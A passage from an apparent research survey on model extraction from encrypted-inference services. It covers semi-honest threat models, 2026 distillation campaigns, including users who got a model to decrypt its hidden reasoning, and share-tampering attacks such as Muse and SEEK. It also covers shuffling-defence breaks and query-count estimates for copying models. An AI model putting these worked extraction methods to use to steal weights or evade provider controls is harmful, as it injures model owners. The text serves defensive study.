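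Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025) study text generation under encryption in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*. They write in an appendix that stopping extraction takes "an extra mechanism such as differential privacy", which they call orthogonal to their work.

In *HE-LRM*, Mahajan, Garimella and colleagues (2025) run a recommendation model under encryption. The model's tables hold a learned vector for every category that can describe a user or product. Mahajan and colleagues regard these tables as the provider's intellectual property and criticise earlier systems that give the tables to the client. Their threat model keeps even the length of the vectors secret, but it doesn't mention clients who learn from the replies. They add that most earlier private-inference systems, including the well-known Gazelle (2018) and Delphi (2020), also assume semi-honest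 parties.

Some papers do not claim to protect the provider. *CryptoGen* (2026) and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) aim only to hide the client's prompts and the generated text from the server. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) treats the model's weights as public.

Other papers, including *Cachemir* (2026) and *FESC* (2026), do promise to keep the weights secret from a semi-honest client. The theorem in *FESC* gives the standard guarantee that the client learns nothing beyond its output and a few public quantities, such as message sizes. *Gecko* (2026) is unusual in describing an attacker who trains a copy of the model on the outputs, but it treats those outputs as information the provider intended to reveal.

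*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveys 20 systems that run language models under CKKS, the encryption scheme HELIX also uses. Its abstract lists differences in how the systems arrange data inside ciphertexts, how faithfully they run the original model, what software and hardware they use, and which results they report. The abstract doesn't mention threat models or extraction, so it isn't evidence for or against the pattern.

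### Separate tools for a separate problem

Even if a trusted third party ran the model, the client would still receive the replies and could train on them. Better cryptography can't change that, so it seems reasonable to leave extraction to whoever decides what the service returns and how often. The scope statements of Nocker and Avitan are consistent with this division, as is the standard definition of security. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also treats the interface with users as a separate risk that remains even if the model runs on protected hardware.

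The survey mentions returning less precise outputs, which makes them somewhat less useful, and limiting queries. Query limits fit the division well because a provider can count queries without reading them, and the survey describes ways to enforce a limit without revealing users' identities to the operator.

Differential privacy, the tool Avitan and colleagues name, fits less well because it normally protects the training data, not the model. Adding noise to the replies might slow a copier, but it would also make the service less accurate for everyone else.

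Other tools have to work on encrypted data. A plain API can round every number before sending it, but an encrypted service has only ciphertexts, so the provider would have to round the numbers without decrypting them. The client could round after decryption, but a copier would skip that step. CKKS offers only addition, multiplication and moving numbers around within a ciphertext, so rounding and comparing require long approximations. In benchmarks that Avitan and colleagues cite, finding the sign of encrypted numbers took between 6 and 27 seconds, depending on the precision, although one pass can handle thousands of numbers.

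Avitan and colleagues' own research shows that the two problems are closely connected. A text generator scores every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. They report that earlier encrypted systems either could pick the highest score only from short lists or decrypted all the scores first. In the second case, the client sees every score because it holds the key. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues needed those scores to recover a model's last layer, and on OpenAI's API they had to reconstruct them from biased queries.

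Their method, CutMax, picks the token while the scores stay encrypted. It subtracts the average from every score, divides by a multiple of the standard deviation, adds 1 and raises the result to an odd power such as 11. Scores below the average shrink and scores above it grow, so after three or four rounds only the highest stays noticeably above zero. For a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, CutMax took 3.4 seconds, compared with 79.6 for NEXUS, one of the systems that Gorbett and Jana suggested for hiding class scores.

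Avitan and colleagues present CutMax as a way to speed up text generation. It also lets a provider return a single token instead of 30,000 scores, which makes it one of the more useful tools against extraction in this literature. A designer who considers extraction someone else's responsibility has no reason to notice this benefit, and might choose the version that decrypts all the scores because it is faster.

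### Cheap protocols now, stronger ones later

According to Al Badawi and colleagues, encrypted inference is roughly four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference, which they consider the main barrier to practical use. Protection against malicious parties usually adds checks to every run, so a researcher trying to make a system usable at all has a good reason to start by assuming semi-honest parties.

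That explains why a paper would leave out altered shares and malformed ciphertexts, but not why it would leave out ordinary queries. A protocol secure against malicious clients still gives every client its output, so even if HELIX were proven secure against them, 1,537 valid queries would copy the head just as well.

The slowness of encryption gives some protection against copying. Suppose an encoder takes 10 milliseconds to embed a text, and therefore about 100 seconds under encryption. One machine would need almost four months to produce the 100,000 pairs that Tamber and colleagues used for their cheapest copies, and more than 27 years to produce the full set of 8.7 million.

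Faster designs such as HELIX lack this protection. Mahajan and colleagues run their whole recommendation model in 154 to 247 milliseconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 queries take between four and seven hours. A provider who relies on slowness to prevent extraction should therefore check after every speed improvement whether queries are still slow enough.

Another defence of semi-honest protocols is that they are a first step. Cryptographers have general methods, called compilers, that turn a semi-honest protocol into one that withstands malicious parties. Goldreich's textbook builds its malicious-security results this way. Applied to a client, the method works roughly as follows:

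1. The client commits to its input. It sends a sealed version that hides the input but that it can't change later.
2. The two parties generate the client's random numbers together, so that the client can't choose convenient ones.
3. With every message, the client proves that it computed the message correctly from the committed input, the random numbers and the messages received so far. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing else. If a proof fails, the provider stops.

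The compiler deals with altered shares, but the client still chooses its input before committing to it. The compiler reduces a malicious client to an augmented semi-honest one, which can send any valid text. The embedding model is therefore as easy to copy through ordinary queries under the compiled protocol as under the original.

A compiler could stop a HELIX client from encrypting vectors it designed itself, if the protocol defines the input as a text. The client would then have to prove that it had run its encoder correctly on some text, and that proof would be very large for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. The general result shows only that a stronger protocol exists, so a customer or reviewer should ask whether the vendor has built one.

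### Contracts, audits and reputation

Semi-honest behaviour may be a fair description of parties who have a lot to lose. Li and colleagues make this case, saying that the assumption suits parties with a basic level of trust. Aumann and Lindell made the idea precise in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), which studies parties who are willing to cheat, but only if they are unlikely to get caught.

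A protocol in their model has a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest party detects an attempt to cheat. For example, one party might prepare ten scrambled copies of a computation, and the other might pick nine at random to open and inspect, then run the tenth. A party who falsifies one copy escapes detection only if that copy is the unopened one, so the deterrence factor is 90 percent. Such a protocol takes more work than a semi-honest one, but usually less than one that makes undetected cheating practically impossible.

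Whether 90 percent is enough depends on the stakes. If a cheat gains $G$ when undetected and loses $L$ when caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as the probability of detection $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Suppose a copy is worth $10,000. If the only penalty is losing a $20 account, the provider has to catch 99.8 percent of attempts to make copying unprofitable. If the penalty is a $1 million lawsuit, catching 1 percent is enough.

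Covert security doesn't deter copying through valid queries, because the protocol's tests detect only deviations from the protocol. To deter copying, the provider needs another way to detect it, such as monitoring accounts, and penalties severe enough to discourage it. Events in 2026 suggest that neither is easy to achieve on an open API.

These cases involve distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. It is a standard technique, but AI companies' terms of service restrict its use by competitors. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

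That is about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, three accounts would be enough to copy a HELIX head, and 150 accounts could collect 100,000 pairs from an embedding service at one text per request. Anthropic also described resellers whose networks replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

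OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, an average of four each. By July 28, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. A limit on queries per account would not have stopped traffic spread this thinly.

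The users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. The service then decrypted the text for them. As OpenAI pointed out, the users didn't break the encryption, so a proof about the encryption alone would not rule this out.

The NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on such campaigns in September 2026. They accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that help users get round regional restrictions and terms of use. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic attributed 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million interactions in six weeks to Alibaba alone. Anthropic called this the "largest known distillation attack" against its models (Uren, 2026).

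Some of the accused have denied the charges. Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, said in July that the company's model Kimi K3 owed its performance to an original architecture and was not a distilled copy of existing models, according to 李's *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026). The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of the model's release, conceded that distillation could not account for Kimi K3's performance.

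A White House official accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's model Fable to develop K3. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a Moonshot employee's reply that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, which would have left 15 days to research, train and release a frontier model. The timing is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch out of Fable's outputs. It is a weaker argument against the claim that Moonshot used some of those outputs, because a developer can add another model's outputs late in training.

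Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers thought the claims lacked evidence. None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Outsiders can't easily settle who was responsible. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and other indicators, but its report doesn't include the underlying records. Johnson notes that OpenAI linked a core group of users to Moonshot without publishing technical evidence.

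The denials concern who ran the accounts and what they trained, but the argument from contracts doesn't depend on either. It fails on an open API if thousands of accounts can break the terms and new ones replace those the provider bans. The companies can see this in their own records, whoever runs the accounts. In November, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reported that OpenAI was banning thousands of accounts a week, and at times tens of thousands. OpenAI removes whole networks at once, which raises the penalty $L$ above the price of one account. Even so, OpenAI would hardly need bans on this scale if its terms of service were enough to keep customers honest.

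All these accusations concern generative models rather than embedding APIs. Anthropic lists reasoning, tool use and coding as the main targets, and the models that the US agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot generate text, code or images. Academic researchers made the copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders described above.

The lack of reported copying is only weak evidence that embedding services are safe. A copier can collect all 8.7 million pairs from OpenAI through one ordinary account in about 11 hours. A customer building a search index sends much the same traffic, so a provider might not notice the copying and would have nothing to report. Copying may also be rare because good encoders are free.

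The argument from contracts is much stronger for a company that licenses an encrypted classifier to ten hospitals or banks. Each customer has signed an agreement, can't easily return under another name, and would risk a lawsuit and trouble with its regulator. By the formula above, even a small chance of detection could be enough to deter extraction.

The chance of detection still has to be more than zero, and copying a HELIX head leaves no trace in the provider's records, because a hospital can solve the equations on its own computers. The provider might find out only through an audit or an informant, or because the hospital stops paying but keeps classifying. The contract doesn't bind a thief who breaks into the hospital's systems. If the hospital has kept its vectors and scores, the thief can compute the head from them, so the contract should say how long the hospital may keep these files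 and how it must protect them.

### Putting the client's privacy first

Many people want encrypted inference because they don't trust a server with medical notes or legal documents. A provider that already offers a plain API has accepted some risk of copying, while its customers may have no other way to keep their texts private. On this view, research should address customers' privacy before model copying.

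This reason is entirely convincing when the weights are public. A hospital that rents a server to run Llama 3 has no model owner to protect, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* says that it doesn't protect the weights.

The security argument in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* covers only what the server sees, so it doesn't establish that the client sees nothing beyond its output. A provider that uses such a design for a secret encoder would need a further proof, and probably a further step to mask the noise in its replies, to be as safe as it would be with a plain API.

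The reason also doesn't fit every paper that leaves extraction out. Nocker and colleagues present protecting the provider's model as one of their two aims, and *Cachemir* puts equal emphasis on protecting the provider's weights and the client's input. A designer who promises to protect both the model and the input should explain what the client can learn from the replies it receives.

### Counting only what a plain API wouldn't reveal

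A more careful version of the argument compares the encrypted service with the plain one. *Gecko* describes the class probabilities a client receives as "an intended API disclosure, not a breach". On this view, the designer is responsible only for what the encrypted service exposes beyond what the plain one already does. This standard is clearer than a general promise to protect the model, and a reviewer can test it by copying the model through each service and comparing the results.

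The comparison is useful only if a plain service already returns the same outputs. Suppose a software company has only run its classifier inside its own product, where outsiders see a single label. If it then offers an encrypted service that returns all the scores, it could truthfully say that the service reveals no more than a plain API returning the same scores would. But the company never had such an API, so its model is now much easier to copy than it was before.

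The provider also needs to still be able to detect copying. Anthropic recognised the campaigns partly by their prompts, which repeated the same structures and concentrated on a few skills. If queries were encrypted, a provider would still have account details, payment records, internet addresses and timing, but it could not read the prompts. A copier could therefore work undisturbed for longer than on an unencrypted service, even if both services returned identical outputs.

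Even a perfect match with a plain API may be a low standard, because Tamber and colleagues copied a text encoder through such an API for less than $300.

### Keeping results comparable

Researchers also adopt the semi-honest model because earlier researchers did. *Cachemir* cites five earlier works for its "standard threat model", and *FESC* also calls its setting standard. Keeping the same model makes scientific sense, because if a new system ran twice as fast but assumed a different attacker, readers couldn't tell whether the speed came from better algorithms or weaker security.

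The 20 systems share a threat model, but Al Badawi and colleagues found that their other differences still make the results hard to compare directly. Comparability also matters mainly to other researchers. A provider who wants to know how quickly a customer could copy its encoder isn't helped by learning that other systems' analyses also left that question out.

Papers can cover extraction and still be comparable with one another. A paper can report its system's speed under the usual assumption, then add what the client receives per query, whether the design is meant to keep the weights secret, and how many valid queries are enough to make a copy of a given quality. For a linear head, one line of algebra gives that number of queries. These facts would fit naturally on the standard card that Al Badawi and colleagues have proposed for reporting the configuration and results of private language-model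 systems.

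## Checking whether an encrypted protocol makes copying easier

An encrypted service that returns the same vectors as a plain API makes copying easier only if the client can also learn something the API would not reveal. A correct semi-honest proof rules this out for clients who follow the protocol, provided the ideal functionality gives them the same output as the API. But a client may alter its messages, the designer may reveal intermediate values to the client to save time, or the protocol may accept inputs a plain API would reject. Researchers have used altered messages and intermediate values to recover weights almost exactly, though apparently only from image classifiers and small text generators.

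### Changing a number without seeing it

In many encrypted services, the client and the server hold the values inside the network as additive secret shares. For example, in arithmetic modulo 100, where 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1, a unit's sum of −3 is written as 97. The server might hold 61 and the client 36, which add up to 97, but neither knows the unit's sum.

The client can change the sum anyway. If it adds 20 to its own share, the shares become 61 and 56, which add up to 117, or 17 modulo 100. The server's share hasn't changed, so the server can't detect the change.

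Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Muse*, turned this weakness into an extraction attack on semi-honest protocols such as Delphi and Gazelle. These protocols work through the network one layer at a time, and the client takes part in every ReLU. An honest ReLU would replace −3 with zero, and the information would be lost. The attacking client prevents this in three steps:

1. Before the ReLU, it adds 20 to its share, so the sum becomes 17.
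2. The ReLU passes on 17 because it is positive. The parties receive new shares of it, such as 80 for the server and 37 for the client.
3. The client subtracts 20 from its new share, leaving 17. The shares 80 and 17 add up to 97, so the next layer receives −3.

The client still doesn't know that the sum was −3, but the ReLU no longer has any effect. A client that does this at every ReLU turns the network into a single linear map.

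The client can also tell the layers apart by choosing what a layer receives. In *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), the client subtracts a large number before the ReLU, which makes the ReLU output zero, and then adds any number it chooses as the next layer's input.

Suppose the unit computes $4x - 7$, applies a ReLU, and has its output multiplied by 2 to give the score. The client forces the ReLU to zero and adds 1 after it. The score is then 2, which is the outgoing weight. Next, the client cancels the ReLU and sends $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The scores are −14 and −6. Dividing by 2 gives the unit's sums, −7 and −3, so its constant is −7 and its weight is 4. A plain API would have returned a score of zero for both inputs.

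Unlike a customer of a plain API, the client also learns the actual size of each weight, because it injects a number of known size between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

### How many queries the attacks take

The attack by Lehmkuhl and colleagues needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack on a plain API at the time. That earlier attack was published in 2020 by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, according to the team's conference slides (*MUSE*, by Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues).

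The targets were convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, with ReLU units. The service returned the full class scores, so each reply supplied one equation per class. Chen and Fan report that the attack needs $1/n_c$ queries per parameter, where $n_c$ is presumably the number of classes. The 2020 attack took about 30 queries per parameter on a digit recogniser. By comparison, a client would need 30 times fewer queries with one equation per query and 300 times fewer with ten, which is consistent with the reported range.

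The depth of the networks is less clear. Srinivasan and colleagues mention tests on networks 100 times deeper than those in the earlier attack, while Chen and Fan list a maximum depth of ten layers for Muse and four for the 2020 attack.

These savings matter to someone who wants the weights. A copier who only needs good task performance can already use far fewer queries than parameters. For example, Tamber and colleagues trained a usable copy with 110 million parameters on 100,000 vectors.

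Returning only a label makes the attack much slower but doesn't stop it. In SEEK, the client first shifts values until two classes are tied. It then subtracts a number before one ReLU and adds the same number back after it. If the unit's sum is 5 and the client uses 3, the ReLU outputs 2 and the client restores 5, so the tie remains. If the client uses 6, the ReLU outputs 0 and the next layer receives 6, which almost always breaks the tie. A binary search finds the number at which the tie breaks, which is the unit's sum. For a negative sum, the client adds a number before the ReLU and changes nothing after it, and the tie breaks once the total becomes positive.

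With these sums, the client can recover a layer's parameters. It sets all the layer's inputs to zero to get the constants, then makes one input nonzero at a time to get the weights. Errors don't build up with depth because the client works on each layer directly instead of working backwards through many layers.

Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. It took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, with an average error of about 0.004 percent in the weights. At that rate, extracting the whole model would take about 536 million queries, or 17 years at one query per second. An attacker could shorten this by using different accounts to extract different layers at the same time, because extracting one layer doesn't require the results from another.

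### What it costs to check the client

To stop these attacks, a protocol has to verify that the client passes on the shares it received. The usual method is a message authentication code, a tag that only someone with a secret key can calculate. Suppose the parties work modulo 101 and the server's key is 7. They hold shares of every value and of its tag, which is 7 times the value, so a value of 5 has the tag 35.

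A client that turns the 5 into 25 also has to raise the tag by $7 \times 20 = 140$, which is 39 modulo 101. It doesn't know the key, so it has to guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Real protocols use far larger numbers. In Muse, a client whose shares fail the check doesn't get the data it needs to evaluate the next ReLU.

Published estimates of the overhead of this protection differ. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that Muse's online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of an equivalent semi-honest protocol and uses 1.4 times as much communication. But *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) says that Muse requires at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, the semi-honest protocol on which it builds.

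The main reason is probably that the online phase is only part of the work. Both systems do most of their cryptography in a preprocessing phase, before the client has chosen its input. According to the slides, Muse's preprocessing takes about 2.2 times as long as Delphi's but exchanges 20 times as much data. So the figure of 15 is plausible for total communication, but it doesn't match the slides' figures for running time, which are about 2.2 in each phase. A hospital that can preprocess overnight will mostly notice the slower online phase, while a customer on a mobile connection will notice the extra data.

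Later protocols need much less communication and time to provide this protection. In *SIMC*, Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022) cut communication by a factor of 23 to 29 compared with Muse and ran up to 11.4 times faster. They say SIMC even outperformed the best semi-honest system of the time. Xu and colleagues made whole models run another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster.

Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) describe the most recent of these protocols in *CRISP*. On a seven-layer image classifier, its online phase took 22.4 seconds and exchanged 136 megabytes of data, compared with 34.5 seconds and 2,244 megabytes for SIMC. CRISP requires the two parties to have matching secret keys in advance. A trusted dealer can supply the keys, or the parties can generate them with another secure protocol. A vendor's quoted costs should include this setup.

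These results weaken the argument that protection against tampering uses too many resources, at least for small image networks. But a proof may not cover the software a vendor runs. SIMC's proof covers only basic garbled circuits, which are scrambled computations that one party prepares and the other evaluates. Fang and colleagues found that SIMC could expose intermediate values if an implementer combined it with reusable garbled circuits, and they used such values to recover one layer's parameters with a mean squared error below 0.0001. mc2-project's *Muse* page describes the published Muse code as an academic prototype in which several components necessary for full security are incomplete.

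A designer can also prevent the client from altering intermediate shares by having the server run the entire network under homomorphic encryption. The client then only sends one ciphertext and receives one back. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes this as an advantage over interactive protocols. The paper's subtitle is "Robust Private Inference against Malicious Client", but its system defends against a different attack, in which the client searches for an input that fools the classifier, for example to pass a face-recognition check. The system adds noise to the scores so that this search takes more queries. A reviewer should therefore ask which attack a "malicious client" claim refers to.

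Encryption can hide model theft from a provider that runs its model on rented servers. In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni describe an attack on outsourced encrypted inference, which they call completely undetectable, in which the outside server colludes with a client to steal the model.

### Attacks on transformers

No one seems to have published a demonstration of a Muse-type attack on a transformer encoder. The protocols described above for malicious clients don't cover transformers either. Fang and colleagues, for example, leave more complex models to future work.

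Recent transformer protocols often have the structure that makes such attacks possible. *EncFormer* (2026) keeps every intermediate value either encrypted or secret-shared, and its proof assumes both parties are semi-honest. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a client could learn something about the weights by altering its shares.

Whether it could extract them depends on the functions between the linear layers. Many transformers use GELU, a smoother version of ReLU that returns large positive numbers almost unchanged, so adding a large shift to its inputs should cancel its effect. Chen and Fan expect their method to work on swish, a similar function, for the same reason. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, and layer normalization, which rescales a whole vector, are harder to cancel. Adding the same amount to all their inputs leaves their outputs unchanged, so an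 attacker would need a different method.

If somebody found such an attack, embeddings would make it very efficient, because an encoder that returns 1,024 numbers could supply up to 1,024 equations per reply. At that rate, 332,000 queries would be enough for a model the size of BERT large, which has 340 million parameters. Tamber and colleagues used 8.7 million queries for their best approximate copies. At 100 seconds per encrypted query, the 332,000 queries would take one machine about a year.

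Transformer weights have also leaked to clients who follow every rule of the protocol. Nonlinear functions take up 75 to 90 percent of the running time in typical protocols, so some designers let the client see the intermediate values and compute these functions without encryption. A client who knows a linear layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights, so the server shuffles the values first. Even 100 values have more than $10^{157}$ possible orders, far too many to guess.

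*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the client can align shuffled vectors by matching their values, without guessing the order. Suppose it receives (1.50, −0.70, 0.20) and then, in a different order, (0.21, 1.52, −0.69). If it knows that the underlying values are nearly the same, it can match 1.50 with 1.52, −0.70 with −0.69, and 0.20 with 0.21. The client still doesn't know the original order, but it can put all the vectors into the same order and solve the linear equations.

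A client can't vary a prompt finely enough to produce nearly identical values, so the researchers used the small random errors that the protocol makes when it rounds. They recovered weights from two small text generators, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, for about $1 in queries. The order of the recovered weights' rows and columns was unknown, but this doesn't affect what the copy computes.

This attack doesn't seem specific to text generation, so it should also concern encoder providers. A semi-honest proof doesn't rule out the attack if the ideal functionality gives the client the shuffled values.

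### Letting the client run a public encoder

*Gecko*, published in August 2026, measures how much its protocol helps someone trying to copy a model. The client runs a public encoder, and only a small private predictor runs under encryption. For instance, a clinic could encode a chest X-ray with a freely available image model, encrypt the result and send it to a company whose predictor recognises pneumonia.

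This saves much time. A query takes 0.4 to 2.2 seconds and uses at most 10.8 megabytes of traffic. With the ResNet50v2 encoder, a query on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, took 0.99 seconds. The designers compare this with 145 and 188 seconds for two protocols that protect a complete ResNet50. HELIX saves time in the same way, but lets the client choose its own encoder.

The designers are concerned about what they call the feature-space shortcut. The output of an image encoder's last layer omits most details that don't help to recognise objects. A copier who has this output only needs to learn to map these features to the predictor's answers, which is easier than learning to map raw pixels to them.

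Gecko therefore takes features from many layers, including early ones that keep more detail. The main version, which uses ResNet50v2, takes 52 groups of features and compresses each to 2,000 numbers with a fixed random projection. The predictor receives all 104,000 numbers and has private weights that set how much each group counts. The client's software converts the returned scores into class probabilities.

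In the main extraction test, the target model sorted photographs into the 101 categories of the Caltech101 dataset. The attacker sent up to 6,400 valid images from another dataset, ImageNet, and trained copies on the returned probabilities. The table shows the copies' accuracy after 6,400 queries.

| Target and its own accuracy | How the attacker built the copy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, 94.5% | Retrained the whole public encoder | 93.1% |
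| Gecko, 95.5% | Retrained the whole public encoder | 85.7% |
| Gecko, 95.5% | Kept the public encoder fixed | 83.4% |
| Gecko, 95.5% | Kept the encoder and projections fixed | 55.8% |

Reusing Gecko's exact components didn't help the attacker, and Gecko was harder to copy than the standard classifier. The designers acknowledge that 85.7 percent is still a substantial risk.

Tests on CIFAR-10 support the idea of a shortcut. With budgets of 200 to 5,000 queries, copies of a predictor that used only final-layer features were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate than copies of Gecko. Both versions had about 100,000 features, so the number of features doesn't explain the difference. Exposing part of a private model's weights raised the copy's accuracy more, by 43 to 44 points at 5,000 queries.

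These experiments leave out a simple attack. In the main version, the private predictor is a single linear layer, as in HELIX. The client receives the layer's scores with their average subtracted, which keeps them linear in the features. With 104,000 features, 104,001 independent replies are therefore enough for the client to reproduce the scores. At 2.2 seconds per query, collecting them would take less than three days. Gecko's medical versions use 88,000 features and answer in about 0.6 seconds or less, so the client would need at most about 15 hours.

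This may also explain the 55.8 percent in the table. The attacker who kept everything fixed had only 6,400 replies to determine 104,001 unknown numbers per class, so the data fitted many different predictors. With enough queries, this strategy would go from the weakest in the table to the strongest. As with HELIX, the exact number of replies needed depends on encryption errors and on how much the inputs vary.

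Gecko's richer features therefore provide useful protection if the provider can enforce a limit of a few thousand queries. A HELIX head can be copied with 1,537 replies, and Gecko's richer features raise that number about 68-fold. However, going from 2,000 features to 104,000 raised the time per query from about 0.3 to 1 second and the traffic from 1.3 to 10.8 megabytes, and the CIFAR-10 predictor was already nearly as accurate with about 20,000 features as with 104,000.

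### Making the client submit genuine encodings

Gecko's threat model assumes that every encrypted vector comes from running the public encoder on a valid input. It excludes clients who make up their own vectors, although the server couldn't detect them.

Made-up vectors help only a little against a linear predictor. They give the client cleaner equations, but the client still needs 104,001 replies. They would help much more against a private predictor with ReLU layers. The attacks that recover such networks through a plain API need almost identical inputs, and a client who can submit any vector can produce them. Gecko's multilayer version uses polynomials instead of ReLUs, so these attacks wouldn't work on it directly.

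The client could prove that it computed its vector from real text. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar design for language models, in which the client runs the public lower layers and the encrypted protocol covers only the private upper ones. A cheating client could submit an intermediate vector that no text produces. The paper discusses preventing this with a zero-knowledge proof that the client computed the vector correctly, but the proof could use up much of the time that the design saves.

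Some protocols already include a much weaker proof. In CRISP, the client proves that it knows the numbers inside its ciphertext. That proof doesn't show where the numbers came from, and the security proof explicitly allows a malicious client to replace its input.

With authenticated data, the client would not have to prove the whole encoder computation. A hospital scanner could encode each image and sign the resulting vector. The client would then prove, without revealing the vector, that its ciphertext contains one with a valid signature. This would also limit ordinary copying, since the client could query only images from approved scanners. But a large hospital may have more than 104,001 such images, and the method doesn't suit a service that must accept any text a customer types.

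The client could also run the encoder inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. The provider would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and accept the risk that someone with physical access breaks the protection. If both parties trust such hardware, they could run the whole model inside it on the provider's side and might not need homomorphic encryption.

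Finally, the provider can move the encoder back under encryption, so that the protocol accepts only raw inputs. For images, this would bring back waits like the 145 to 188 seconds in Gecko's comparison. It would still allow meaningless inputs, such as images made of random pixels.

Even if a protocol prevented all tampering and accepted only genuine inputs, a client could copy the encoder with ordinary queries, as it could through a plain API.

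## Choosing defences and testing them against an attacker who adapts

A provider can return less information, slow down accounts that behave like copiers, or mark its vectors so it can recognise a copy later. All of these can hinder a copier who doesn't know about the defence, but one who does can often undo much of the effect. Researchers have tested many of these defences only on image encoders or against copiers who didn't try to get round them. For a text-embedding service, limiting accounts and queries looks more dependable than changing the vectors, because honest customers need accurate vectors as much as copiers do.

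### Returning less information

Liu and colleagues, who published the StolenEncoder attack in 2022, also discussed three ways to degrade the vectors. The provider can keep only the largest numbers and set the rest to zero (top-k), round every number, or add noise. In one case, this kind of defence cut a copy's accuracy from 78.1 to 42.1 percent, according to Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *BESA*. Their own attack repairs the vectors before training on them:

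1. The copier trains a collection of its own encoders, 128 by default, and applies each known defence to them. This gives it pairs of clean and degraded vectors.
2. For each defence, it trains a classifier to recognise vectors that the defence has changed.
3. For each defence, it also trains a network that turns degraded vectors back into clean ones.
4. It queries the target, uses the classifiers to identify the defence behind each reply, repairs the vector and trains the copy on the result.

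The classifiers identified the defence correctly at least about 98 percent of the time on simple image datasets, and slightly less often on harder ones. Top-k, for example, is easy to recognise because it leaves so many zeros.

Ren and colleagues added these steps to three existing attacks. The largest gain in accuracy was 24.63 points, from 71.2 to 95.9 percent, on handwritten digits when the provider combined rounding with noise. Gains on harder images were usually smaller. With noise alone, one attack improved from 62.3 to 78.6 percent on CIFAR-10. With rounding alone, another improved from 68.3 to 72.8 percent on ImageNette, a small set of photographs. The results don't include copies of undefended encoders, so they don't show how much of the accuracy lost to the defences these steps recovered.

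The attack also worked when the copier had prepared for two of the defences and faced the third, with gains of 3 to 18 points. These figures are less reliable, because the simplest attack without BESA scored 79.7 percent against top-k on the digits in one set of results and 57.4 percent in the other. BESA's training shouldn't affect an attack that doesn't use it.

Preparing the attack took about four to nine hours on two gaming graphics cards, and the copier can reuse the trained networks against other targets. All the tests used image encoders.

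A copier may not even need to repair noisy vectors. Let $t$ be the target's true vector, $n$ random noise that averages zero, and $s$ the copy's vector. If the copier trains by minimising squared distance, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s-(t+n)\rVert^2=\lVert s-t\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert n\rVert^2.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the copy, so the best copy is still the one that returns $t$. The copier needs more pairs because of the noise, but the errors average out over a large training set.

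An honest customer can't average them out the same way, because a search compares individual vectors. Suppose a provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in a 1,536-number vector of length 1. The similarity between two such vectors then has a random error of about 0.015. A search engine would often misorder documents whose similarities differed by less than that.

### Charging more for suspicious queries

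PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to recognise copiers by their queries. It measures the distances between a client's inputs and raises an alarm if they no longer follow a bell curve. Many attacks on image classifiers at the time used artificial inputs, which produced unusual distances. A copier who sends real web passages, as Tamber and colleagues did, is much harder to detect this way.

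In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed making clients solve a computational puzzle before they receive each answer. The puzzles get harder as a client's queries reveal more information about the model. They reported that this could raise a copier's computing effort up to a hundredfold while at most doubling that of regular users. The provider still needs a measure that distinguishes copiers from regular users.

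In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023), that measure is how much of the embedding space a client's queries cover. Someone sorting photographs of house numbers gets vectors from a small part of the space, while a copier wants them from all of it.

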